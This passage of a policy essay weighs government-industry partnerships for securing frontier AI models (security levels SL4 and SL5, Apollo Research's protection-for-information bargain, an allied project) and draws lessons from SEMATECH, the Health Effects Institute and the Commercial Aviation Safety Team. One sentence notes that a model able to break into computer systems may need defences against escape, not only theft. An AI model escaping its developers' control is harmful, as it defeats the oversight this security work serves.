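Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach SL4 with their own money, but Belfield doubts that they would choose to. Staff might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or usual software. They might also have to disclose their finances and drug use, and ask permission before attending a conference abroad. Researchers who dislike this could leave for a competitor with looser rules. American law also generally stops companies from turning away foreign citizens unless the government requires them to. Belfield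 therefore expects companies to reach the top two security levels only if the government requires and helps all of them to do so.

### How the experts ranked partnerships

Gekker and colleagues interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven experts estimated the effort each project would require, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on each.

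The researchers then converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 4 is worth 10 points and a 5 100 points. Partnerships for large investments in security averaged 38.5 points and ranked sixth out of 68 projects. The top project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, scored 46.9.

At most 14 people voted, and the scale was so steep that one person could change the order considerably. Partnerships would have dropped out of the top ten if one expert had given them a 4 instead of a 5, and risen to fourth or higher if one had given them a 5 instead of a 4. It is safer to conclude that this group considered partnerships important than to read much into their sixth place.

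Partnerships scored 0.17 on cost-effectiveness, well outside the top ten. The score is importance divided by effort, then divided by the number of existing efforts plus one. An online library of security advice came first with 2.29, although the experts thought it far less important than partnerships. The formula favours small, neglected projects, so a low score is not a strong argument against something as large as a partnership. It does suggest starting with measures that take less effort, such as government background checks for staff with access to sensitive models, which scored 0.48.

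Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, a security company whose researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of the three, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it. RAND gave independent reviewers the full list of interests and asked them to check whether the method could favour anyone who stood to gain. That was a sensible precaution, but it can't show how a differently chosen group would have voted. The same people have also shaped much of the debate. Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo helped write both the 2024 report that defined the security levels and the proposal for governments to help companies reach the highest one.

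### What a government could contribute

Gekker and colleagues describe five kinds of partnership:

- Infrastructure: secure data centres, possibly built to military specifications.
- Knowledge: government hackers who test a company's defences using methods that private testers can't easily copy.
- Research: public support for long-term work on encryption and secure engineering.
- Regulation: security standards that companies can realistically meet.
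- Finance: grants or subsidies towards the cost of protection.

One of their suggestions is to let companies use sites run by the US Department of Energy, which already protects nuclear secrets.

These offers help explain what a partnership would add to a law. A company can't run its own counterintelligence service or give its buildings the legal protection of a classified site, so an order to reach SL5 would fail without government help. The financial help is harder to justify, since critics can reasonably ask why taxpayers should help some of the world's richest companies guard their own property.

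Gekker and colleagues argue that companies should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost of measures that mainly protect the nation. This argument has some merit at SL5. But they estimate that companies can pay for SL3 and SL4 themselves, so subsidies for those levels would mostly replace private spending. Even at SL5, a government could charge companies for its special services. The case for public funding is stronger for research that every developer could use, such as work on tamper-proof hardware for storing weights.

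Gekker and colleagues also suggest a minimum standard for all companies, so that careful firms are not at a disadvantage to careless ones. They want the standard to be technically feasible and propose working it out with the companies. Companies could ask for an easy standard and call anything harder impossible, but officials who have never run an AI data centre could set one that is not feasible. Officials could take the companies' technical advice, make the final decision themselves, and have independent auditors check the results. Gekker and colleagues support independent audits but suggest running them through a joint board of government and industry, which would give the companies a say in their own inspection.

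### Protection in return for information

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a bargain that involves little or no cash. It starts from the fact that companies use their most capable models internally before selling access to them. A company could keep such a model to itself for a long time and use it to speed up its own AI research while officials knew very little about it.

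Under the bargain, the government would offer guards for data centres, threat assessment teams and priority help during an attack. It could also provide reliable energy, land and faster permits. In return, the company would tell a government agency what its internal models can do, which safety tests they have undergone and which employees can use them. The two sides would also prepare joint emergency plans. In the most dangerous cases, officials might be able to veto the use of a model.

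Companies had already asked the US government for some of these things. Anthropic wanted an additional 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and quicker security clearances for AI staff, while OpenAI proposed voluntary partnerships with the government. The exchange also makes practical sense because guards and security engineers need to know what they are protecting. For instance, a model that can break into computer systems may need defences against escape as well as theft.

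A government that helps AI companies with power and permits instead of cash is still subsidising them. Where electricity is scarce, supplying a data centre leaves less for factories and towns, and exempting it from planning rules may leave its neighbours with noise and pollution. The argument for the subsidy is that the public gets information about potentially dangerous models that companies otherwise have little reason to disclose. But a government that is keen to build data centres may grant the permits and power anyway, which would leave it with nothing to offer in exchange for that information.

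The arrangement could also make officials reluctant to act on what they learn, especially if they come to see the company's success as a national goal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends giving the public only general information about internal models, partly to avoid fuelling a race between developers, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if the agency became too lenient. Supporters of the arrangement can answer that a regulator with poor incentives and good information is still better than one that knows nothing. Giving the two jobs to different agencies would be safer, as would requiring the disclosures by law so that a company could not end them by turning down the benefits.

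### Sharing the cost among allies

Belfield's proposed joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies would be much larger. American security agencies would guard its site. Belfield estimated that, if past trends continued, training one leading model would cost between $10bn and $100bn within a decade, and the computers used to train it would typically cost about ten times as much. Security would account for only part of the project's costs.

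If allies shared the cost, each government would borrow less than the United States would have to borrow alone, and lenders might charge less because the risk would be more widely spread. Allies could also help in other ways. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies that are essential for making advanced chips, and Canada and France have plenty of energy. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries that pay more get more technology and earlier access. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield acknowledges. Allies already benefit when an American company keeps a dangerous model out of hostile hands, so asking them to contribute would reduce free riding.

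Both objections are strongest here. The companies would profit from a project that several governments had helped finance. At a later stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the project, leaving its corporate members with no serious competitors. The governments would be supervising a venture in which they had invested billions.

Belfield responds to the first objection that investors would provide much of the money, and that companies won't take part willingly unless they can profit. Belfield responds to the second that several democracies would watch one another. Allies would expect to be consulted and could leave if they disliked what they saw. This would be better than a secret national project, but Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions, and an ally that had spent billions and come to rely on the project's models would find it hard to leave.

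An allied project could also leak secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, and ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely national one but more secure than a private one. Allies that mainly want better protection could take the smaller step of jointly funding research on secure hardware, without sharing any models.

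### SEMATECH, a measured precedent

The United States has matched private research money with public money in a strategic industry before. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department matched their contributions with up to $100m a year, about half of the budget. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to measure how SEMATECH affected its members' own research spending.

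SEMATECH worked on better ways to manufacture chips but did not design or sell them. Of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, about 220 were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m. This was hard on small firms, because a company with sales of $20m had to pay 5% of them, while one with sales of $3bn paid only 0.5%.

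Irwin and Klenow used the annual accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They calculated each company's research spending as a share of its sales, counting SEMATECH dues as research. They estimated how membership changed that share, allowing for the company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and trends across the industry.

Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, depending on the years and the statistical method. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4% as a rough middle figure. The members in their sample had sales of $20.7bn in 1991, so they spent about $300m a year less on research than they otherwise would have. That is about 9% of the industry's research spending.

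A fall like this can be good news. Suppose four companies each spend $10m testing the same new machine. They then form a consortium that tests it once for $10m, and the government pays half. Together the companies now spend $5m instead of $40m, and they learn just as much. They save $30m by not repeating the test and $5m because taxpayers cover it. If they would have formed the consortium anyway, the government's $5m has replaced private money. If they needed the subsidy to get started, the subsidy has made the research cheaper without producing any more of it.

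SEMATECH's members cut their spending by about three times as much as the government contributed. Public money replacing private money one for one could explain only about a third of the fall, and less duplication is the most natural explanation for the rest. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the companies mainly saved money by sharing results, which they had good reason to do even without a subsidy. If the government's money had committed them to extra research that also helped their rivals, their spending should have risen by up to $100m a year.

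The estimate rests on only six of the 14 members, because the sample was limited to companies whose main business was chips, which left out giants such as IBM. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the method did not account for. Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether members were getting as much useful research as before, because the productivity figures were too erratic.

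*SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, challenged Irwin and Klenow's interpretation, which assumed that shared research simply replaces a company's own. Shared research can also make further research worthwhile. If two companies split the cost of three preliminary projects, each may then be able to afford a fourth that it could not have justified before. The savings may also attract new companies to the industry, which will do their own research. Flamm and Wang added that a subsidy can be justified even when rivals can't copy the results, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention.

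They also called the measured fall small and only marginally significant. That seems too harsh, since all four estimates based on sales were more than two and a half standard errors from zero. Their objection to the policy conclusion is more convincing, because a fall in spending alone can't show whether the subsidy was wasted.

The best evidence on that question came after government funding ended in 1996, when SEMATECH's members paid more than they had before. They evidently thought the consortium was worth its full cost by then, so it probably didn't need a permanent subsidy. It may still have needed government money at the start, when nobody knew whether competitors could work together. Three members had left by 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving too much of its money to equipment makers instead of developing advanced manufacturing processes.

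AI companies probably duplicate a lot of security work too, since each has to protect similar computers from the same spies. If they pooled that work, their security budgets might fall while their defences improved, so a government should judge a partnership by how well those defences withstand independent test attacks, not by how much its members spend. But AI companies would have less reason than the chipmakers to keep working together once the subsidy ended, because better manufacturing made chips cheaper and raised profits, whereas SL5 would make research slower and more expensive. A security consortium would probably need a legal standard to last as long as SEMATECH did.

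### When rivals may work together

SEMATECH benefited from the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which gave registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and companies had worried that joint research might count as such an agreement. Under the Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A registered consortium that loses a case normally pays only for the actual damage, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act does not protect companies that use a research project as cover for sharing prices or dividing up customers.

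A joint project to design secure hardware fits this law fairly well. Regular conversations about unreleased models are riskier because they can reveal a company's commercial plans. Ball warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies could breach antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, and recommended sharing it through the government or a private body instead.

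Agreements to slow AI development are riskier still. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

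The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not joint security research, but a security agreement could raise the same issue. If companies promised one another not to train a more powerful model until all had reached SL4, they would be limiting what they offer customers. A government could impose the same rule by law without an agreement between competitors.

### What has been adopted

No government appears to have adopted any of the three proposals in full, though some parts exist. Testing agreements already let officials examine some unreleased models, but the announced terms don't offer energy or permits in return. According to Gekker and colleagues, the Department of Energy also works with AI companies, mostly on using AI for science.

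Work on standards has gone furthest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that operates within a charity and is drawing up a technical plan for Security Level 5 (SL5). Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements, which companies have no duty to follow.

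In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and the links between them. The programme would let the government and companies adopt Security Level 5 (SL5) if they need it, without requiring every company to do so now. SL5 would take at least five years to reach, so a government that started only after a major theft would be without it for at least that long.

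## The Health Effects Institute, funded by a regulator and the industry it regulates

The Health Effects Institute is an American non-profit that funds research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and vehicle makers have jointly funded it since 1980. In 2000 the institute confirmed the findings of two studies behind air quality standards that industry groups had challenged, and vehicle makers still fund it. The AI partnerships are too young to show whether companies keep paying after research goes against their interests.

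### The dispute over vehicle emissions

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and each side used research to defend its position. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, called this "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* and said it did not advance understanding. The mistrust lasted into the 1980s, when truck makers faced regulation for the first time and were suspicious of the process, according to *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an India Environment Portal interview about the institute's work.

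The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives spent 1978 and 1979 looking for a way to produce research that both sides could trust, and they launched the institute in 1980. Its charter was to support and evaluate research on the health effects of vehicle emissions, according to Watson's *Project History and Organization*. Archibald Cox, the lawyer who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate, was its first chairman and served until 2001.

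The 1977 law probably reduced free riding, because a vehicle maker that stayed out of the institute would still have had a legal duty to test its emissions. AI companies can leave most of the partnerships described so far without taking on any such duty.

### Keeping sponsors away from the results

The institute lets its sponsors influence which subjects it studies but not what the studies conclude. Under the rules as Greenbaum describes them, sponsors have less power at each successive stage of the work.

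| Decision | Who makes it | What sponsors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors | Approve or reject candidates |
| Which subjects matter most | The institute, in a five-year plan | Give their views |
| Which studies to fund | The Research Committee, after a competition | Nothing |
| Whether the results are sound | The Review Committee | Nothing |
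| Whether to publish | The institute, which must publish all results | Nothing |

Both sides have to accept the directors, so neither can fill the board with its own supporters. In 2020, for instance, the Health Effects Institute announced two new directors after its industry and government sponsors approved them. The 11 directors serving in 2025 were mostly senior academics, and the institute listed none of them as an employee of the EPA or a vehicle maker.

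The board appoints both scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals and picks the winners. In the institute's energy programme, which has the same structure, this committee also advises researchers while they work, according to HEI Energy. After months or years of advising, its members may want a study to succeed, so the Review Committee, which did not help choose the study, judges the results. The UK's Alignment Project also separates advisers from judges, but it lets funders score proposals and attach conditions to grants.

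Researchers can publish in scientific journals whenever they like, but they also have to give the institute a final report on every analysis they performed, including those that found nothing. The institute publishes this report with a commentary by the Review Committee, so neither researchers nor sponsors can hide an unwelcome result. The institute also has full access to the underlying data and tries to make it available to other scientists.

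The institute takes no position on policy. Its board worries that if it recommended, say, a stricter limit on diesel fumes, people would suspect that its later studies were designed to justify the recommendation.

These safeguards are cheap. In the year to June 2025, the Health Effects Institute spent about $403,000 on reviewing studies and $4.8m on the studies themselves, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Review therefore added about eight cents to each dollar of research. Publication and communication cost another $2.1m, though the institute would have spent some of that anyway.

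Sponsors still have some power because they decide every five years whether to renew their funding. A board that wants the money to continue has a reason to avoid subjects that both sponsors dislike, and the rules do less to prevent this than to protect studies the institute has already chosen.

### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

The institute's best-known project checked other people's research. By the 1990s, scientists had found that more people died on days when the air contained more fine particles. But if most of the victims were already close to death, pollution might have shortened their lives by only a few days. To find out whether it shortened people's lives by years, researchers had to follow large groups for a long time.

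The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed more than 8,000 adults for up to 16 years and compared death rates with pollution levels in their cities. An American Cancer Society study, published in 1995, followed about 550,000 adults for seven years. Both linked particle pollution to higher death rates, according to edie's *New study confirms health risks from smaller particulates*.

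The EPA relied on these studies when it set new air pollution standards in 1997. Lawmakers and industry groups then questioned whether the studies were reliable. A lot of money depended on the answer, and there were also reasonable scientific doubts. People in a polluted city may die younger because more of them smoke or work in dusty jobs, and researchers can correct for such differences only if they measure them well.

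Critics could not easily check the work because it relied on the personal records of people who had taken part in confidence. Publishing the records would have exposed the participants, but keeping the records secret meant asking industry to accept expensive rules on trust. DieselNet reported that the EPA, Congress and industry all asked the institute to reanalyze the data independently. The institute's team got access to all the data and kept the participants' identities private, so a body that the critics partly funded could inspect the records for them.

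A team led by Daniel Krewski did the work in two parts, which the institute published as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). The team first compared a sample of the original records with the data that the researchers had analysed, then repeated the original calculations. In the second part, it tried other statistical models to see whether the link between pollution and death depended on the original researchers' choices.

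The audit of the Six Cities data found few errors. The team checked about 250 records and found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes of death, an error rate of 0.8% for each. Records of exposure to dust and fumes at work were less accurate, with 14 and 15 discrepancies in 249 questionnaires, or about 6% each. These errors mattered because dusty work was a rival explanation for the deaths. But they would have created a false link with pollution only if they followed a pattern, such as understating dusty work mainly in the dirtier cities.

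The reanalysis confirmed the original findings of both studies. Companies had helped to pay for a result that supported rules they would have to obey, which is the kind of evidence Porter and Kramer's critics would ask for. The test was imperfect because fine particles also come from power stations and other sources, so vehicle makers faced only part of the cost of the rules.

### The effect on policy and the objections that remained

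The institute says that the reanalysis strengthened the scientific case for regulating fine particles. After it, critics of the 1997 standards could no longer argue that nobody independent had seen the data. Its influence on later rules is harder to isolate, because many other studies had appeared by then. In 2024 the EPA lowered its main annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A federal appeals court upheld the lower limit in June 2026, according to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026).

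A reanalysis can find mistakes in data or calculations, but it cannot correct for differences that were never recorded. Nobody had assigned people at random to clean or dirty cities, so the cities might have differed in some way that neither study recorded. If they did, a second team using the same records would get the same misleading answer. This objection is especially strong for a comparison of only six cities.

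The institute responded with further research. A later study extended the American Cancer Society follow-up to 18 years and covered up to 116 cities, which makes it less likely that a few unusual places explain the result. The institute also chose three teams by competition to study low levels of pollution, on which there had been little evidence. Their work covered 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans.

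Another way to answer the objection is to study what happens to people's health when the air gets cleaner, which the institute calls accountability research. In 2025 it published a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Local schemes to cut traffic congestion seemed to have had little effect on births. The institute therefore published a result that favours regulation in the same report as one that is awkward for officials who promised health benefits from congestion schemes.

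Some critics continued to object that regulators rely on data the public cannot see. The EPA took up this objection in a proposed transparency rule, which would have given less weight to studies whose underlying data others could not obtain. The institute responded formally in 2020. The rule would have made research based on confidential medical records harder to use, even if a body like the institute had checked it thoroughly. The reanalysis offers a reasonable alternative to making data public, but it works only while both sides trust whoever does the checking.

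Governments can also accept research but give it less influence over policy. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The agency could make that change without disputing any findings about fine particles.

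### An early audit

When the institute was six years old, Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine it. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported that the EPA and 24 manufacturers funded the institute. It had started 49 projects, at an estimated cost of $15m, and completed four. Officials from the EPA and industry told the auditors that the institute's work was credible, objective and of high quality. The auditors agreed about the quality and found no reason to stop funding it.

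The EPA considered at least 44% of the projects highly relevant to current policy. A sponsor that gives up the right to choose projects should expect some that it would not have chosen. The auditors recommended a more open dialogue between the EPA and the institute so that more of the research would suit both. More dialogue would also give the EPA more influence, so following this advice very far would weaken the institute's independence.

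GAO also calculated that the EPA obtained $2 of research for each federal dollar. This follows from the equal split in funding and does not show that the partnership increased company spending, because the companies might otherwise have spent as much on the tests that the law required. The public and the companies still gained, because the EPA could use research that companies would not immediately dismiss. GAO did not measure that benefit, which may well have been worth more than the money.

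The institute has since funded more than 390 projects and published more than 275 reports, according to its *About HEI*. The 1986 audit covered only a small part of this work and came 14 years before the reanalysis.

### Federal funding in 2025 and 2026

Around the time of the reanalysis, the EPA still paid half of the institute's core budget and 28 manufacturers paid the rest. The EPA later awarded the institute $25m for 2015 to 2020, about $5m a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The core grant had fallen to $2.2m by the year to June 2025.

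| Income, in millions of dollars | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other income | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

The EPA's total payments rose by about 10%, but more of the money was for a specific purpose. The energy contracts pay for research on subjects such as air and water pollution near oil and gas wells. The air pollution grant, which supports the institute's original work, fell by 48%. Part of that fall may reflect when the institute recorded its costs, since the grant runs for several years and these accounts cover only one.

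Excluding the energy contracts, the EPA's share of the two sponsors' money fell from 45% to 30%. The institute used to describe its support from government and industry as "balanced funding" and now calls it "joint funding". That balance was a large part of its claim to be neutral. If industry pays 70% of the core budget, people will more easily suspect it of having more influence, even if the rules stay the same.

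The figures also show why the ratio of private to public money is a poor measure of success. Industry gave $1.22 for each dollar of the EPA's core grant in the first year and $2.36 in the second. The ratio rose only because the government paid less, and industry did not make up the difference.

The institute spent $2.5m more than it received in the year to June 2025 and $2.2m more the year before. Its net assets fell from $10.6m to $5.9m over the two years. The latest fall is less alarming than it looks, because it came entirely from money that donors had given for particular purposes. The funds the institute could spend freely rose slightly, but only to $2.1m, less than two months of its total spending.

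Upheaval at the EPA has since made its support less certain. In 2025 the agency began to break up its Office of Research and Development, which had run the institute's grant (E&E News, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*). The Trump administration also proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by 54.4%, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a highly critical report by an environmental research group. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved $8.8bn, a reduction of 4% (CASA, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations*). A House subcommittee proposed a 20% cut for 2027 (E&E News, *4 takeaways from House Interior-EPA spending bill*).

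These figures are for the whole agency, which can protect a small grant when its budget falls or end one even when its budget grows. The institute was still operating in November 2026, when it invited young scientists to apply for three years of research funding (Health Effects Institute's *Announcements*). But the EPA's core grant had become less stable than the industry's funding. Supporters of AI partnerships usually worry that a company will leave, and the institute's experience suggests they should also plan for the government losing interest.

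### Whether the public believes jointly funded research

The institute persuaded companies and officials to accept the same research. Whether ordinary people trust research more when a public body and a company pay for it together is a separate question. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three online experiments in the United States.

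In the first experiment, 526 people read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Besley and colleagues varied only the partners, drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Each person saw one of the 15 possible combinations. They rated the partnership's fairness from 1 to 7, for example on whether it would hide important findings or use the best evidence. They also said whether they would rely on the results when choosing what to eat and whether the government should pay attention to them.

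The second experiment, with 627 people, used the same design, but the study was about the possible health benefits of genetically modified grain, and the Food and Drug Administration took the place of the disease agency.

| Partners | Fairness, trans fats study | Fairness, modified grain study |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Company and government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
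| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Agency, university and non-profit | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Adding Kellogg's lowered the fairness score across all the combinations by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Adding the government agency barely changed it (−0.02 and −0.03). Adding the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, while adding the university had no clear effect.

A government partner therefore did not cancel out the damage from the company's presence. The agency raised people's willingness to use the results of the trans fats study by about 0.27 points, but the company lowered it by 0.68. In the modified grain study, the agency had no clear effect on this measure. Each combination of partners had only 26 to 50 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit from pairing a company with an agency, but a large one is unlikely.

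In the trans fats study, Kellogg's scored 0.92 points higher with all three partners than alone, a statistically reliable difference. Its partners scored 0.73 points lower with Kellogg's than without it, although that difference was not reliable by itself. A company may therefore gain credibility from a partnership while the public body that vouches for it loses some.

In the third experiment, 222 people described the strengths and weaknesses of the trans fats partnership in their own words. Of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% of those who read about one without it. In the Kellogg's group, 69% called the company a problem, often because they expected it to skew the results to protect its profits. Thirty percent thought the other partners might keep it in check.

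The participants were online workers who spent a few minutes reading about an imaginary study, so the exact scores would probably not carry over to a real partnership. Besley and colleagues also chose organisations that people had viewed relatively favourably in an earlier test, so a less popular company might do more damage and a less popular agency might help even less.

### Telling people about the safeguards

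Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence*, then tested whether people would trust a company's involvement more if they knew about safeguards. The study described up to three safeguards: rules to keep the other partners from influencing the university's researchers, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all the data and analyses. The Health Effects Institute uses versions of all three.

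In the first of two new experiments, with 1,263 people, partnerships that included Kellogg's scored between 0.96 and 1.27 points lower for fairness than a university and a non-profit working together. The rules on influence raised the score by 0.42 and the advisory board by 0.28. Open data added 0.17, too little to distinguish from chance.

Besley and colleagues described these benefits as limited. That is fair for open data, but the rules on influence made up for about two fifths of the 1.02 points lost when Kellogg's joined the university. The experiment may also have understated the value of safeguards, because everyone in it, including the comparison group, read that the partners were setting up a procedure to reduce conflicts of interest. It therefore measured the effect of describing a particular safeguard rather than the effect of having one.

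The second experiment, with 1,076 people, tested combinations of safeguards. One safeguard was better than none, but two or three were no better than one. The highest score for any partnership between the university and Kellogg's was 5.20, below the lowest score for the university and the non-profit, 5.51.

These results replicate the main 2017 finding, though largely the same researchers obtained them, using the same company. Adding the non-profit to a partnership between Kellogg's and the university improved the score by only about 0.06 points this time, which weakens a hopeful result from the earlier work. A company therefore could not expect to repair its image by inviting a critic to join.

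These findings don't show that the institute's safeguards are pointless. The experiments measured what people expected from a study, not whether the study was sound, and a duty to publish protects the results even if nobody knows the duty exists. The officials, lawmakers and company scientists who most needed to trust the reanalysis also differed from the people in the experiments. They knew how the institute worked, had years of its research to judge it by, and agreed to let it examine the data before they knew what it would find.

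An AI partnership could therefore succeed with one audience and fail with the other. If OpenAI helped pay for a test that found a serious flaw in its own model, it would find it harder to dismiss the result as the work of a hostile regulator. If the same test found nothing wrong, many people would probably trust the result less because OpenAI had helped pay for it.

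## The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines and regulators share safety data

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is an American group of airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies. It identifies the main causes of fatal airline accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them. Its government members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control. The team's members supply their own data and staff, and each pays for its part of the remedy, whereas the Health Effects Institute's sponsors pay other people to do research.

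According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% in the team's first decade. No AI safety partnership can cite a result of that size, so it is useful to know how much of the fall the team caused.

### Thirteen fatal accidents in 30 months

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who worked with the team for more than ten years, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the accidents caused a crisis of public confidence in flying.

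In the longer term, the industry also faced more crashes as traffic grew, even if the accident rate stayed low, and passengers notice the number of crashes more than the rate. The fatal accident rate for large US airlines had stayed at or below one per million departures for about three decades, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000). GAO estimated that at the same rate, traffic growth would raise the number of fatal commercial accidents in the United States from six a year to nine by 2007. Boeing expected the world's fleet of large jets to nearly double by 2016, which implied almost one destroyed aircraft a week.

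In January 1997, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union formed a group to coordinate their safety work. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an account by Bozin, an executive of the airline association, explains that the founders accepted that the government's role was critical but chose to start without it. A month later, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years and urged the industry and government to work together. By mid-1998, the industry group and the government agencies were merging into a single team, with one chair from each side.

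Members send senior officials who can commit their organisations to specific actions. The team is voluntary, but each member is expected to support any measure the team agrees on.

### From crash reports to cockpit warnings

The team first targeted controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. In one such accident, in December 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people.

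A group of analysts wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes of this kind. They listed everything that had gone wrong, including problems the official investigators had not mentioned, and proposed remedies for each. They then scored the 106 proposed measures on how well they would prevent such crashes.

A second group judged whether each measure was practical, considering the technology, cost, effect on daily operations, timetable, need for new regulation and public acceptance. Eight projects passed this review. A permanent committee later began comparing projects across different hazards. It weighted each past accident by its severity, estimated how much of that risk a project would remove, and compared the benefit with the cost. The team turned down measures that would have cost a lot and added little safety.

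The first project was a terrain warning system that looks ahead of the aircraft. The simpler device that US airlines had carried since 1974 did not look ahead, so it gave crews less time to react. The Controlled Flight Into Terrain Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) gave each member a task and a deadline.

| Who | Task | Planned date |
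|---|---|---|
| FAA | Issue a technical standard for the equipment | Late 1999 |
| FAA | Issue a rule requiring it | Early 2000 |
| Aircraft makers | Fit it in all new airliners | Early 2001 |
| Airlines and makers | Fit it in existing airliners | Early 2005 |
| Project leaders | Report the final results | Spring 2006 |

The planners expected the work to cost about $328m for the airliner fleet. They planned to judge its success by the share of aircraft equipped and by whether crashes into terrain fell to zero.

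The FAA issued the rule in March 2000 and set a deadline of March 2005. The FAA's final report to the team, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), stated that no US-registered airplane with the system had ever crashed in this way. This is strong evidence that the equipment works but weaker evidence that the partnership made a difference, because US accident investigators had recommended the technology after the Cali crash and the FAA proposed its rule in August 1998, three months before the team's analysts delivered their results. By 1999 the main airlines were already fitting the system to about 4,300 aircraft, more than 90% of the US airliner fleet.

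The team therefore gave the largest airlines, the manufacturers and the FAA a common timetable and someone to check progress, but it did not discover the remedy and probably did not have to persuade those airlines to buy it. The rule covered the operators that had not volunteered. GAO found that the wider FAA safety programme, to which the team belonged, moved fastest on hazards that others had already studied. The team may have added more on loss of control in flight, the leading cause of aviation deaths in the United States. Its analysts identified 292 possible measures for this less settled problem.

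### How much of the 83% belongs to the team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in full planeloads. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. CAST's *Fatality Risk Overview* counts 43.9 planeloads lost in about 118 million US airline flights between 1987 and 2000, or 3.7 per 10 million flights. An 83% fall from that level would leave 0.6. At 12 million flights a year, losses would fall from about 4.5 planeloads a year to about 0.75.

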